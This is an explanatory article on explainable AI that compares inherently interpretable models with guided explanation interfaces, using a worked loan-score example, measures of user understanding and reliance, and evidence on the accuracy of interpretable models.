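# Guided explanation interfaces and inherently interpretable models: which helps users understand AI decisions?

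## What are the two routes, and what counts as understanding?

Explainable artificial intelligence is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Lenders use AI systems to assess credit risk, doctors use them in diagnosis, and some courts use them in setting bail. Many of the models are black boxes, meaning that users can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation between them, because it is too complex or because the model's owner keeps it secret.

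A developer can help that user by choosing an inherently interpretable model, one whose computation is simple enough for a person to read and follow, such as a short points score. A designer can help by building a guided explanation interface, which splits the explanation of a decision into steps and leads the user through them in an order that the system sets or suggests. A system can use both routes, because the first concerns the model and the second concerns the interface.

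### One refusal, explained twice

An invented loan rule makes the difference concrete. A bank computes

score = 20 + 0.5 × income (in thousands) − 0.6 × debt ratio (in percent) + 3 × years in job − 15 × missed payments

and approves the loan at 40 points or more. The debt ratio is the share of income that goes to repaying debts. One applicant earns 48,000, has a debt ratio of 35 percent, has spent four years in the same job and has missed one payment. Everyone starts with 20 points. Income adds 24, the debt ratio takes away 21, the years in the job add 12 and the missed payment takes away 15:

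20 + 24 − 21 + 12 − 15 = 20

That is 20 points short, and the bank refuses.

The bank could explain this by giving the applicant the rule. The applicant then has all the information about the decision, and can work out that a clean payment record would have brought the score to 35, still a refusal, and that a clean record plus another 10,000 of income would have brought it to exactly 40. But the applicant has to think of doing these calculations and get them right.

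Alternatively, the bank could explain the same refusal on four screens. The first shows the score of 20 next to the 40 needed. The second names the two things that lowered it, debt and the missed payment. On the third, the applicant guesses whether a clean payment record would have been enough, then sees that it would have raised the score only to 35. The last gives a combination of changes that would raise it to 40. This version is easier to follow, and it answers the question most refused applicants probably have. But it leaves things out, so someone can click through all four screens without learning that a year in the job is worth three points.

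Those four screens could look the same if the score came from a neural network with millions of parameters. The "21 points for debt" would then be a post-hoc explanation, produced by a separate method after the network had run, and it might not match what the network had computed.

### The model and its presentation

Whether a person can read the model and how the system presents its decision are separate questions, though people often merge them. Combining the answers gives four kinds of system, and researchers have built something close to each.

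In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants had a readable model without guidance: they saw the weights on the screen but had no steps to follow. Others saw predictions from the same kind of regression with the weights hidden, which made a simple model a black box.

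*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied a black box explained without guidance. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on whether a borrower will default. Participants got a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, which they had to interpret on their own. The shading of each cell showed how far that input had pushed the prediction up or down. This is a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output.

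The guided black box comes from *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), which is also about loans. Its scripted chatbot offers three categories of question, then specific questions within the category the user picks. It then gives an explanation and repeats the process. Users may leave after seeing at least two different explanations.

Examples for the readable and guided cell are the hardest to find. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) predicted bike rentals with an Explainable Boosting Machine, a model that adds up one separately plotted curve per input. Participants took a short tutorial on reading the curves, and one group could then consult a panel of written questions and answers. Only the tutorial had a set order, so this is guidance in a fairly loose sense.

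| | Guided | Unguided |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable model** | Bike-rental curves with a tutorial and written guidance | Apartment-price regression with its weights on screen |
| **Black-box model** | Loan model behind a scripted chatbot | Random forest behind a spreadsheet of shaded cells |

The table is mainly useful for interpreting experiments, because it shows whether two systems differ in presentation (same row), in the model (same column), or in both. An experiment comparing the apartment regression with the loan chatbot would change both, as well as the task, so nobody could tell which change had produced the result.

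An "unguided" explanation can be static or exploratory. A static presentation is a fixed page or picture that the user can only look at. An exploratory interface lets users choose what to inspect or change, in any order. He and colleagues also built an exploratory dashboard, with the chatbot's five explanation methods under separate tabs. The literature tends to separate interactive from non-interactive explanations instead. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, surveyed 100 papers and counted 44 interactive explanation set-ups and 42 non-interactive ones, but a free dashboard and a fixed walkthrough both count as interactive. Much of the evidence on "interactive explanation" is therefore about exploration or conversation, and can be applied to guided sequences only with some caution.

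Choosing a simple type of model does not by itself make anyone understand it, because whether a model is readable depends on the reader. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, a 2026 paper, argues that switching to a simpler architecture is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, because what matters is how simple the model is to think about, which can differ from how simple it is to compute. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues go further and treat interpretability as something no one can observe directly. In their view, researchers can vary the number of inputs, the visibility of the weights or the interface, but must then measure what people are able to do.

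### Testing what a user understands

The most common objective test is simulation, in which users predict the model's output for a new case. In the loan example, they might predict whether the bank will approve another applicant who earns 60,000 and has a debt ratio of 30 percent, two years in the job and no missed payments. The correct answer is no, because the applicant's score is 38. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave participants 20 practice cases with feedback, then 20 without, and counted how many of the later predictions matched the AI's.

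People can make correct predictions from a wrong theory. For example, someone who believed that the bank refuses everybody earning under 65,000 would be right about both applicants so far. In a study by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

Questions about the effect of a change are better at revealing this. If the original applicant had been in the job for eleven years instead of four, the score would rise to 41 and the bank would approve. Someone who believed in the income rule would get this wrong. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) describes earlier work that used this kind of question alongside deriving and checking outputs. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites one experiment in which a manipulation task revealed differences that simulation had not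 shown. Refused applicants also want to know the answer to this kind of question. An interface that answers it directly gives a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which changes to the input would have changed the decision.

Spotting a model's mistake is a different skill from simulating the model. An applicant with an income of 300,000, a debt ratio of 95 percent, one year in the job and three missed payments scores 71, comfortably an approval, because the rule adds half a point per thousand of income with no upper limit. A person could simulate the rule perfectly and not see that this approval is questionable, since that takes some knowledge of debt as well as of the model. To measure whether people spot mistakes, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which their model priced far too high, and recorded how far participants moved away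 from its figure. Kruschel and colleagues asked participants to pick, from six options, the range of an input in which the model was most wrong.

Another measure is self-report, in which users answer questions such as "On a scale from 1 to 7, how well do you understand how the bank decides?" Self-report is very easy to collect, but it is weak evidence of understanding.

All of these tests measure how well users understand the model. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that they do not directly establish whether users have understood the explanation. An applicant who sees "missed payment: −15" might take it to mean a 15 percent lower chance of approval. A wrong answer to a simulation question would not show that this misreading caused the error.

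### The illusion of explanatory depth

Self-reports of understanding are subject to a bias that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to believe that one understands a mechanism better than one does. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how Rozenblit and Keil first showed it. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings were lower after they had to explain the mechanisms. A later estimate put the difference at about half a standard deviation. Other researchers have since found the same pattern for government policies and among experts in their own fields.

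One proposed cause is that people confuse knowing the names of the parts with knowing how the parts work together. An applicant who can name everything the bank looks at (income, debts, job and missed payments) may feel they fully understand the loan rule without knowing any of its weights. Chromik and colleagues suspected that feature attributions encourage this confusion, because giving each input a separate share hides how the inputs interact. In their study, participants did rate their understanding lower after being tested on it. Easy access to information may add to the problem, since *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people count whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge.

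A published rule might leave less room for the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil found it weaker for procedures, such as cooking pasta, than for mechanisms, and working out a loan score is a procedure with an obvious end point. This is an inference from the psychology, though, and the rule would help only users who do the calculation. There is more direct reason to doubt users' sense of understanding when they are given explanations of black boxes. Baer and colleagues found that self-ratings tracked simulation accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, which ordinary users cannot check.

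### Trust and reliance

Understanding is often a means to using the system well. Trust in a system is different from reliance on it. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, while reliance is acting on the system's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation.

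In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the reliance people reported on a questionnaire correlated moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425). The correlation accounts for about 18 percent of the variation, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

When the decision is a number, the usual record is the weight of advice:

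weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|

Suppose a loan officer would lend 10,000, the model recommends 6,000, and the officer settles on 9,000. The officer has moved 1,000 out of a possible 4,000, which gives a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the advice made no difference, and 1 means the officer adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the officer and the model initially agree. It also ignores direction, so an officer who reacted to the advice by raising the loan to 11,000 would also score 0.25. Nor does it measure whether the advice was good.

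For yes-or-no decisions, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do take this into account. Both require the user to decide once alone and once more after seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often users switch to correct advice after a wrong first choice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep a correct first choice against wrong advice:

RAIR = switches to the correct advice / all cases with a wrong first choice and correct advice

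RSR = correct first choices kept / all cases with a correct first choice and wrong advice

Suppose the officer reviews 100 applications. In 20 of them the officer's first choice is wrong and the model is right, and the officer switches in 12, so RAIR is 0.6. In another 10 the officer is right and the model is wrong, and the officer keeps the original choice in 4, so RSR is 0.4. The other 6 are cases of over-reliance, meaning the officer followed the model's advice when it was wrong. In the remaining 70 the two initially agree, and both measures exclude these cases because it is unclear whether the officer relied on the model. Either figure alone can mislead, since an officer who always copied the model would get a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while one who never switched would get a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

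Researchers also use cruder measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two: the agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the advice. If the officer keeps the 70 decisions that already matched the advice, the agreement fraction is 0.88 and the switch fraction is 0.6. Neither measure shows that a third of the switches were mistakes.

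*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Thirteen reported over-reliance separately. The older definition of over-reliance includes cases in which the user had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI confirmed it, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

RSR in particular can be based on very few decisions. In a study by He and colleagues, each participant saw ten loan cases with advice that was right 70 percent of the time, so each person had at most three chances to reject wrong advice. Asking people to decide before they see the advice may also change the behaviour being studied. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate an apartment's price before seeing the model, those who could see the model's weights corrected its errors better than similar participants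 had in the earlier experiments, possibly because they had looked carefully at the apartment first.

### Who the users are

The applicant, the loan officer and an auditor checking the bank's model would want different explanations. The applicant cares about one decision and what would change it, so the relevant test is to ask about the effect of a change. The officer is what Chromik and colleagues call an operator, someone who stands between the developers and the people affected and may have to answer for the outcome. An officer needs to notice when the advice is wrong in the case at hand, and RAIR and RSR measure how well officers do this. An auditor wants the whole rule and its effect across many applicants, so four screens about one refusal would be of little use. For instance, the auditor may want to check whether three points for each year in a job puts young people at a disadvantage.

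Most experiments put laypeople in the officer's role. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices, often crowd workers who had no background in the task and faced few consequences for a bad decision.

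## What does an inherently interpretable model show its users?

An inherently interpretable model shows users its computation, which may be a sum, a set of questions or a page of curves, and people read these quite differently. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* and sorted them by what a reader can do with them. A small decision tree is simulatable, meaning a person can work through all of it by hand. A weighted sum is decomposable because each part has its own meaning, even if there are too many parts to add up mentally. With a few methods, the reader can follow only the procedure. For instance, a nearest-neighbour model copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases, which is easy to describe but provides no general rule.

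### Weighted sums and points scores

The loan rule is a linear model, like the apartment-price regression. It is also sparse because it uses only four inputs, although banks usually hold far more information about an applicant. Training methods such as lasso regression keep the rule short by penalising large weights, which reduces many weights to exactly zero.

Such a model mainly shows users how much of a change in one factor offsets a change in another. One missed payment lowers the score by 15 points, and it takes five more years in the job, another 30,000 of income or a debt ratio 25 percentage points lower to make up for it. These trade-offs are the same for every applicant, and anyone with the formula can work them out without seeing any decisions.

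The weights are easy to misread, though, because each depends on the unit its input is measured in. Each missed payment has a weight of 15 and each 1,000 of income has a weight of 0.5, so missed payments look thirty times as important. But if applicants' incomes range from 20,000 to 120,000 and their missed payments from zero to three, income can change the score by up to 50 points and missed payments by up to 45.

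A points score is a linear model with whole-number points that people can add up in their heads. The bank might print a card that starts everyone at 20, adds 5 for every full 10,000 of income, subtracts 6 for every full 10 percentage points of debt ratio, adds 3 for each year in the job and subtracts 15 for each missed payment. The original applicant gets 19 points on this card and is still refused. With a clean record and an income of 58,000, the same applicant would get exactly 40 under the original formula but 39 on the card. Users can rely on the card if the bank uses it to make decisions, because the card is then the model. But if the bank uses the formula and hands out the card as a summary, some applicants will work out the wrong answer.

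### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. A bank that trained a small tree on its past loans might end up with this:

- Has the applicant missed any payments?
  - If yes: is the debt ratio below 20 percent? Approve if it is, refuse if not.
  - If no: is the income at least 55,000? Approve if it is. If not, approve only applicants with at least five years in the job.

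The original applicant has missed a payment and has a debt ratio of 35 percent, so the tree leads to a refusal after two questions. Those two conditions fully explain the decision, and income and years in the job did not affect it. In a weighted sum, by contrast, every input contributes to nearly every decision.

This tree is a different model from the loan score, and the two sometimes disagree. The applicant from the simulation test, who earns 60,000 and has no missed payments, scores 38 and fails under the formula, but the tree approves them. A reader who follows the tree's branch for people with a clean record can also see that it ignores their debts, a flaw that would let it approve someone who earns 56,000 and spends 95 percent of it on repayments.

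A rule list puts the same decisions in a single chain. The bank refuses anyone with a missed payment and a debt ratio of 20 percent or more; otherwise it approves anyone with a missed payment; otherwise it approves anyone earning at least 55,000; otherwise it approves anyone with five years in the job; otherwise it refuses. Read alone, the second rule seems to reward missed payments. It makes sense only if the reader remembers that the first rule has already refused applicants with both a missed payment and a high debt ratio. Readers have to keep more earlier rules in mind as the list gets longer.

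Ordinary tree software picks the question that looks best at each step. A newer method, Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, searches for a small tree that is provably the best of its kind, and the resulting trees are usually smaller. However, Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly optimise for a sparse structure take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

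### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) keeps the addition of a linear model but replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_j(x_j)

Here x_j is the value of input j, f_j is the curve for that input, b is a constant and E[y] is the expected outcome. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. The loan score has this form, with b = 20 and four straight lines as its curves: 0.5x for income, −0.6x for the debt ratio, 3x for years in the job and −15x for missed payments.

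In a GAM these lines can bend. Suppose the income curve rises by half a point per thousand up to 100,000 and is flat after that. The original applicant still gets 20 points, but the heavily indebted applicant earning 300,000 gets −29 instead of the 71 points given by the straight-line rule. To see how many points income adds, a user finds the applicant's income on the horizontal axis of the income plot and reads off the height of the curve. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) builds its curves from many small trees, so they look like staircases and can follow sudden changes.

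The heights of the curves need careful reading because software usually shifts each curve so that its average over the data is zero, which makes b the average prediction. If the bank's average applicant earns 50,000, has a debt ratio of 30 percent, has been in the job for five years and has missed 0.4 payments, then b is 36 and the original applicant's contributions are −1 for income, −3 for debt, −3 for the job and −9 for the missed payment. The total is still 20. But income, which added 24 points in the first version, now appears to count slightly against the applicant, because the comparison is with an average applicant instead of someone with no income.

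Users can also misread the scale. For a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, g is normally the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the outcome. A contribution of +1 then raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises one of 90 percent only to 96 percent. A user who read the heights as percentage points would be wrong in nearly every case.

A plain GAM cannot represent an interaction, in which the effect of one input depends on another. Developers can add terms for selected pairs of inputs:

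g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Each f_jk is a surface, which software usually draws as a heat map with one input along each axis. Suppose the bank takes off another 10 points when an applicant has both a missed payment and a debt ratio above 30 percent. The original applicant's score then drops from 20 points to 10. This extra deduction results from the debt and the missed payment jointly, since fixing either would restore all 10 points, so there is no longer a single answer to how many points the debt took off.

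### What a readable model guarantees

With all of these models, the user sees the same rule that made the decision. Billa and colleagues call this rule an exact representation of the model's internal logic. It also covers every case, including people who have never applied, so an auditor can test the formula before the bank uses it. For example, the auditor could notice the missing cap on income and object before any rich applicant with enormous debts applied.

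These guarantees no longer hold if a dashboard shows only the ten largest of forty curves, or if the bank changes the rule and leaves the old one on its website. They also cover only the step from the inputs to the decision, so if the bank has recorded a missed payment that never happened, the formula will still take off 15 points.

A readable rule does not answer every question directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture slides from SLDS LMU, points out that counterfactual explanations remain useful for inherently interpretable models. These explanations can be exact because the model's rule is known.

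Users may not be able to follow the rule a model shows them. Sokol and Vogt argue that some models count as interpretable because their structure satisfies the constraints of a specialist field, and that people without expertise in that field may not understand them. Most loan applicants can understand "debt ratio" after a sentence of explanation, but a medical score built on blood chemistry might be just as short and mean nothing to the patient.

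The patterns in a readable model are also not necessarily causal. An applicant can see from the loan rule that each extra year in the job adds three points. But the rule does not show that staying in a job makes people more likely to repay, because people who stay may differ in other ways, such as having a wealthier family. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a GAM built from simple threshold rules, warns that learned rules can reflect bias, measurement artefacts or sampling patterns, and that nobody should treat them as causal thresholds until experts in the field have checked them.

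In their bike-rental study, Kruschel and colleagues deliberately trained their EBM on too little data, and its curve for wind speed then showed more rentals in high winds. The curve shows exactly how the model uses wind speed, but it gives readers a false idea of how wind affects cyclists. Decision-makers are likely to mistake the model's behavior for a fact about the world, since they tend to want causal answers. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers giving a list of influential variables to managers who want to know what would happen if they intervened. In their view, even technically sound models lead to wrong decisions this way.

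### Where readability breaks down

Size is the most obvious limit. The loan score takes nine operations: four multiplications, four additions or subtractions and a comparison with 40. The tree takes two or three comparisons. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, used this kind of count in an experiment where 1,000 participants had to simulate a model or answer questions about the effect of a small change to the input. Participants made more mistakes as the number of operations rose. They did better with decision trees and logistic regression, which is a weighted sum for yes-or-no outcomes, than with neural networks.

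An operation count measures the work needed for one case, which can be small even when the model is too large for anyone to understand as a whole. A decision tree ten questions deep needs at most ten comparisons for any applicant but can have 1,024 endpoints. A refused applicant could follow their own path quite easily, but an auditor checking how the bank treats all applicants would have up to 1,024 paths to compare.

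Even a model that counts as fully readable, with only a modest set of curves, is hard for many people to understand. In the bike-rental study, 42 participants worked through 16 practice cases with the EBM's plots. They then answered, on average, about 48 percent of the questions about the model correctly, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

Interactions between inputs add to the charts a user has to read, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Four inputs can form six pairs, and twenty can form 190. Software keeps only the most useful pairs, but many may remain. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested EBMs with pairwise terms on 24 datasets. The models used about 15 heat maps on average, in addition to a curve for every input.

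The same paper proposes the conditionally additive local model (CALM), which replaces heat maps with several curves for an input, each with a condition for when it applies. In the bike data, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am the contribution is +246 rentals on a working day, when people commute, and −122 on a day off. A plain GAM would average the two into one curve that is wrong for both. To choose the conditions, the training procedure first fits a black box, finds inputs whose effects vary a lot from case to case, and splits the data where doing so reduces that variation most. It then fits a curve for each part. The procedure uses the black box only to choose the splits, and the finished CALM makes predictions without it.

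In the CALM paper's user study, 25 people, 13 of whom rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, answered multiple-choice questions about how the prediction changes with the hour. They used CALM's curves first, then the curve and heat maps of a GAM with pairwise terms. They got 54 percent right with CALM and 34 percent with the heat maps. These figures appear to be averages of two questions. On how long it takes for the hour to lower the prediction by 50 rentals, 40 percent were right with CALM and 12 percent, or three people, with the heat maps. On the other question the scores were closer, at 68 and 56 percent.

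The comparison is not entirely fair. Everyone saw CALM first, after five warm-up questions on a made-up model, and nobody had a warm-up with the heat maps. The researchers did not vary the order, so practice or tiredness could account for part of the gap. But participants had already seen similar questions about the bike data before they reached the heat maps, which should have helped. Unfamiliarity with heat maps probably doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the 13 more experienced participants, for whom heat maps are a standard tool, got only 30.8 percent right with them and 65.4 percent with CALM. With such a small sample, the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that people can read a GAM with pairwise terms just because researchers classify it as interpretable.

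CALMs have a similar problem as they grow. When a change in one input switches another input to a different curve, the prediction jumps, but the first input's curve does not show it. In the bike model, temperature has different curves before and after about 6:30 am, so a user comparing 6 am with 7 am must allow for a hidden change of 36 to 334 rentals. Letting each input have more curves improves accuracy but makes the plots harder to read. The typical error on the bike data fell from 73.7 rentals with up to two curves per input to 62.4 with four and 56.7 with eight. The researchers themselves say that a reader can answer questions at a glance with two curves but not with eight.

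Correlated inputs cause a problem that is harder to notice, because the model looks as simple as before. The loan rule gives half a point per thousand of income plus three points per year in the job. If everyone in the bank's past data earned exactly 12,000 for each year in the job, as the original applicant does, a rule with 0.75 points per thousand and nothing for the job would give all of them the same scores. The applicant would get 24 + 12 points under the first rule and 36 + 0 under the second. The past data cannot show which rule is better, although time in the job matters a good deal in the first and not at all in the second. The scores would differ only for people who broke the pattern. Someone with the applicant's income and ten years in the job would get 54 points for the two inputs under the first rule and 36 under the second. Real correlations are weaker than this, but the weights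 can still be partly arbitrary. Users can read correctly what the model does and still be unable to tell that an equally accurate model would have led to different reasons for the decision.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Few people would accept a model that made many more mistakes just because they could read it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that developers should design interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards, partly because she considers those explanations unreliable. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, goes further, arguing that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box and complaining that most developers never try to build an interpretable alternative.

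One reason to expect that an accurate interpretable model exists is that many different models usually predict about equally well on the same dataset. If there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple, though this isn't guaranteed and depends on the data. The argument is most plausible for tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as income or number of missed payments, because people have already done much of the work of describing each case.

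Several comparisons of GAMs with black-box models support Rudin on tabular data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) tested nine kinds of GAM on ten datasets from areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance, and found that the best did as well as unrestricted models. *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* found that GAMs lost only 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points on a standard accuracy measure when predicting patients' deaths and lengths of stay. The largest comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), tested seven GAMs against seven common machine learning models on twenty datasets, in 68,500 model runs. It concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

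"No strict trade-off" means that a readable model need not be worse, but a broader comparison suggests that it is worse on average. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ranked 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The best version of the EBM was rated 1292, compared with 1532 for LightGBM, a black box that adds up the predictions of many decision trees, and 1569 for the top model, a neural network. LightGBM's 240-point lead means it should beat the EBM on about four datasets in five.

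Black boxes have improved since Kruschel and colleagues first posted their benchmark in September 2024. The newest models for tables, which came out later, are tabular foundation models, large neural networks that developers train in advance for tables in general. A bank would give the network its past loans together with the new application and get a prediction back, so there would be no separate loan rule to print. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports September 2026 ratings on TabArena's datasets of 1910 for the company's best model and 1404 for LightGBM. These figures cannot be compared with the 2025 ones, because ratings shift as new models join, and Prior Labs did not include EBMs. But since LightGBM was already ahead of EBMs, the gap between EBMs and the best black box has almost certainly grown.

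Elo ratings count wins and ignore their size, and the size matters more to a bank or a hospital. *TabTune* (2025) puts the usual advantage of tabular foundation models over boosted trees such as LightGBM at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. In 10,000 loan decisions, that would be 200 to 400 fewer mistakes. The CALM paper's results give a better idea of how much the gap varies from one dataset to another. They include XGBoost, a black box of the same type as LightGBM:

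| Dataset and measure | GAM | GAM with pairwise terms | CALM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit, accuracy | 72.8% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS), accuracy | 68.3% | 68.4% | 67.8% | 66.4% |
| Intensive care, accuracy | 88.6% | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.0% |
| Customers leaving a company, accuracy | 88.7% | 95.9% | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| Hourly bike rentals, typical error | 100.2 | 54.8 | 62.4 | 39.4 |

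On the credit and re-arrest data, the plain GAM did at least as well as the black-box model, XGBoost. Pairwise terms added almost nothing there. On the credit data, 21 heat maps of these terms came with an improvement of a tenth of a percentage point, well within the noise. A lender with similar data would lose no accuracy by using the plain GAM, the most readable of the four models. The data on departing customers contains interactions that a plain GAM misses, but both kinds of interpretable model that can represent interactions matched XGBoost. On the bike rental data, even these extended models had a much larger error than XGBoost, and the plain GAM's error was more than twice XGBoost's.

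Rudin's claim therefore seems right for some of the decisions she had in mind, but too strong as a general statement about tabular data. A developer cannot tell in advance which case applies, so it makes sense to train both kinds of model and measure the difference. Choosing among the interpretable models also requires testing. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, were consistently the best interpretable methods for predicting numbers. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did little to predict which method would perform best.

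### Images and language

The case for inherently interpretable models is much weaker for images and text, because the raw inputs mean little on their own. Readers can understand a column called "missed payments", but they learn almost nothing from the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. A GAM with a curve for every pixel would still be additive and exact, but it wouldn't help them understand the model's decisions.

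Rudin lists computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes. One approach is a prototype-based classifier, which compares a new image with stored examples. A user might see that the model labelled a bird a sparrow because its head resembled the head in a particular training photograph. This is easy to grasp, and someone who knows birds can judge whether the comparison is reasonable. In most such systems, though, a neural network measures the resemblance, so the user can see which photograph matched but not why it matched.

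Converting text or images into table columns does not avoid the problem. Prior Labs tested its models on 40 datasets that combine ordinary columns with a column of text or images. For models that cannot handle text or images directly, the standard procedure is to have a neural network turn each one into a long list of numbers, then compress the list to 30 numbers. A GAM could plot a curve for each of the 30, but users could not tell what a high value of the 17th number means, because the GAM's inputs would come from a black-box neural network.

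Developers can try to name the intermediate numbers. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first scores the input on a list of concepts that people understand, and a simple rule then combines the scores. A bank sorting customer complaints might use concepts such as "mentions a fee" and "threatens to leave". Staff could see how many points each concept added to a complaint's priority, just as with the loan score, and could correct a concept the model got wrong. But the network that scores the concepts is still a black box, and its score for "threatens to leave" may reflect something else, such as an angry tone.

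Language models that write text are even harder for users to understand. They pick one word or part of a word at a time, so even if developers built a model around named concepts, each choice would have its own list of how much each concept contributed. A 300-word answer would come with at least 300 lists. An ordinary user could look up why one surprising word appeared, but could not learn how the model reached its answer by reading all the lists. Widely used chatbots do not provide such lists, since they run on black-box models.

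## How does an interface walk a user through a decision?

Users of a black-box model have no rule to read, so they can learn about a decision only through an interface. A large interpretable model raises a similar problem, because few people will study forty curves to understand one refusal. In either case, the designer of a guided interface has to choose what the explanation contains, divide it into steps, and decide the order and timing of those steps. Many interfaces also let users ask questions or try out changes, and a few check whether users have understood the explanation.

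Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 53 publications, which found that designers arranged explanations in a sequence more often than in a hierarchy, a matrix or any other layout.

### The refused applicant, screen by screen

Even with a model as simple as the loan rule, the designer's choice of content affects which reason the applicant reads first. Debt took off the most points counting from zero, but the missed payment lowered the score most relative to the bank's average applicant. A designer who wants to show why this applicant did worse than others would therefore put the missed payment first.

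As in the earlier sketch, the first screen shows the score next to the 40 points needed, the second gives the main reasons for the refusal, and on the third the user guesses whether a clean payment record would have led to approval. The second screen now lists the missed payment before the debt ratio and has a button that shows the smaller effects of income and years in the job. Users who have just read that the missed payment was the main reason may well guess that a clean record would have been enough, but the score would then be 35, which is still a refusal.

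On the fourth screen, the applicant keeps the clean record and moves a slider for the debt ratio. At 25 percent the sum becomes

20 + 24 − 15 + 12 = 41

and the bank would approve. The last screen checks what the applicant has learned by asking about a clean record and a debt ratio of 30 percent. That gives 38 points, a refusal. An applicant who expects an approval has understood that less debt helps, but not how much it helps, so the interface could return to the slider and point out that each percentage point is worth 0.6.

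The fourth screen shows only one of many routes to an approval, and it isn't very practical, since nobody can go back and make a missed payment. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that lets users refine this kind of explanation by adding and removing constraints. The applicant could keep the missed payment and income fixed. One remaining solution is a debt ratio of 25 percent and nine years in the job, which also scores 41. This is less encouraging but a better answer for someone deciding whether to apply again.

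*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 200 laypeople that used a similar cycle of guessing, explanation and testing. Participants guessed what a model would predict about a person's income and then saw its prediction. One group picked questions from a panel and got the answers one at a time in a chat window. The other group got all the same answers in a single written report. Everyone then guessed the model's prediction for a slightly changed version of the same person, with the changes highlighted.

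In a final test without explanations, the group that had picked questions predicted the model's outputs better. Both groups worked with the same model and had to guess before each explanation, so guessing cannot account for the difference. It must have come from choosing the questions, getting the answers in small pieces, or both. The experiment supports splitting up an explanation, but it doesn't show that an order set by the designer works better than one chosen by the user.

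### From a short reason to the full detail

Progressive disclosure means showing a short explanation first and adding detail only when the user asks for it. The idea comes from early word processors, which hid advanced controls so beginners would make fewer mistakes. Springer and Whittaker (2018) applied it to AI explanations in *Progressive Disclosure*, after two studies of the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is while the user types.

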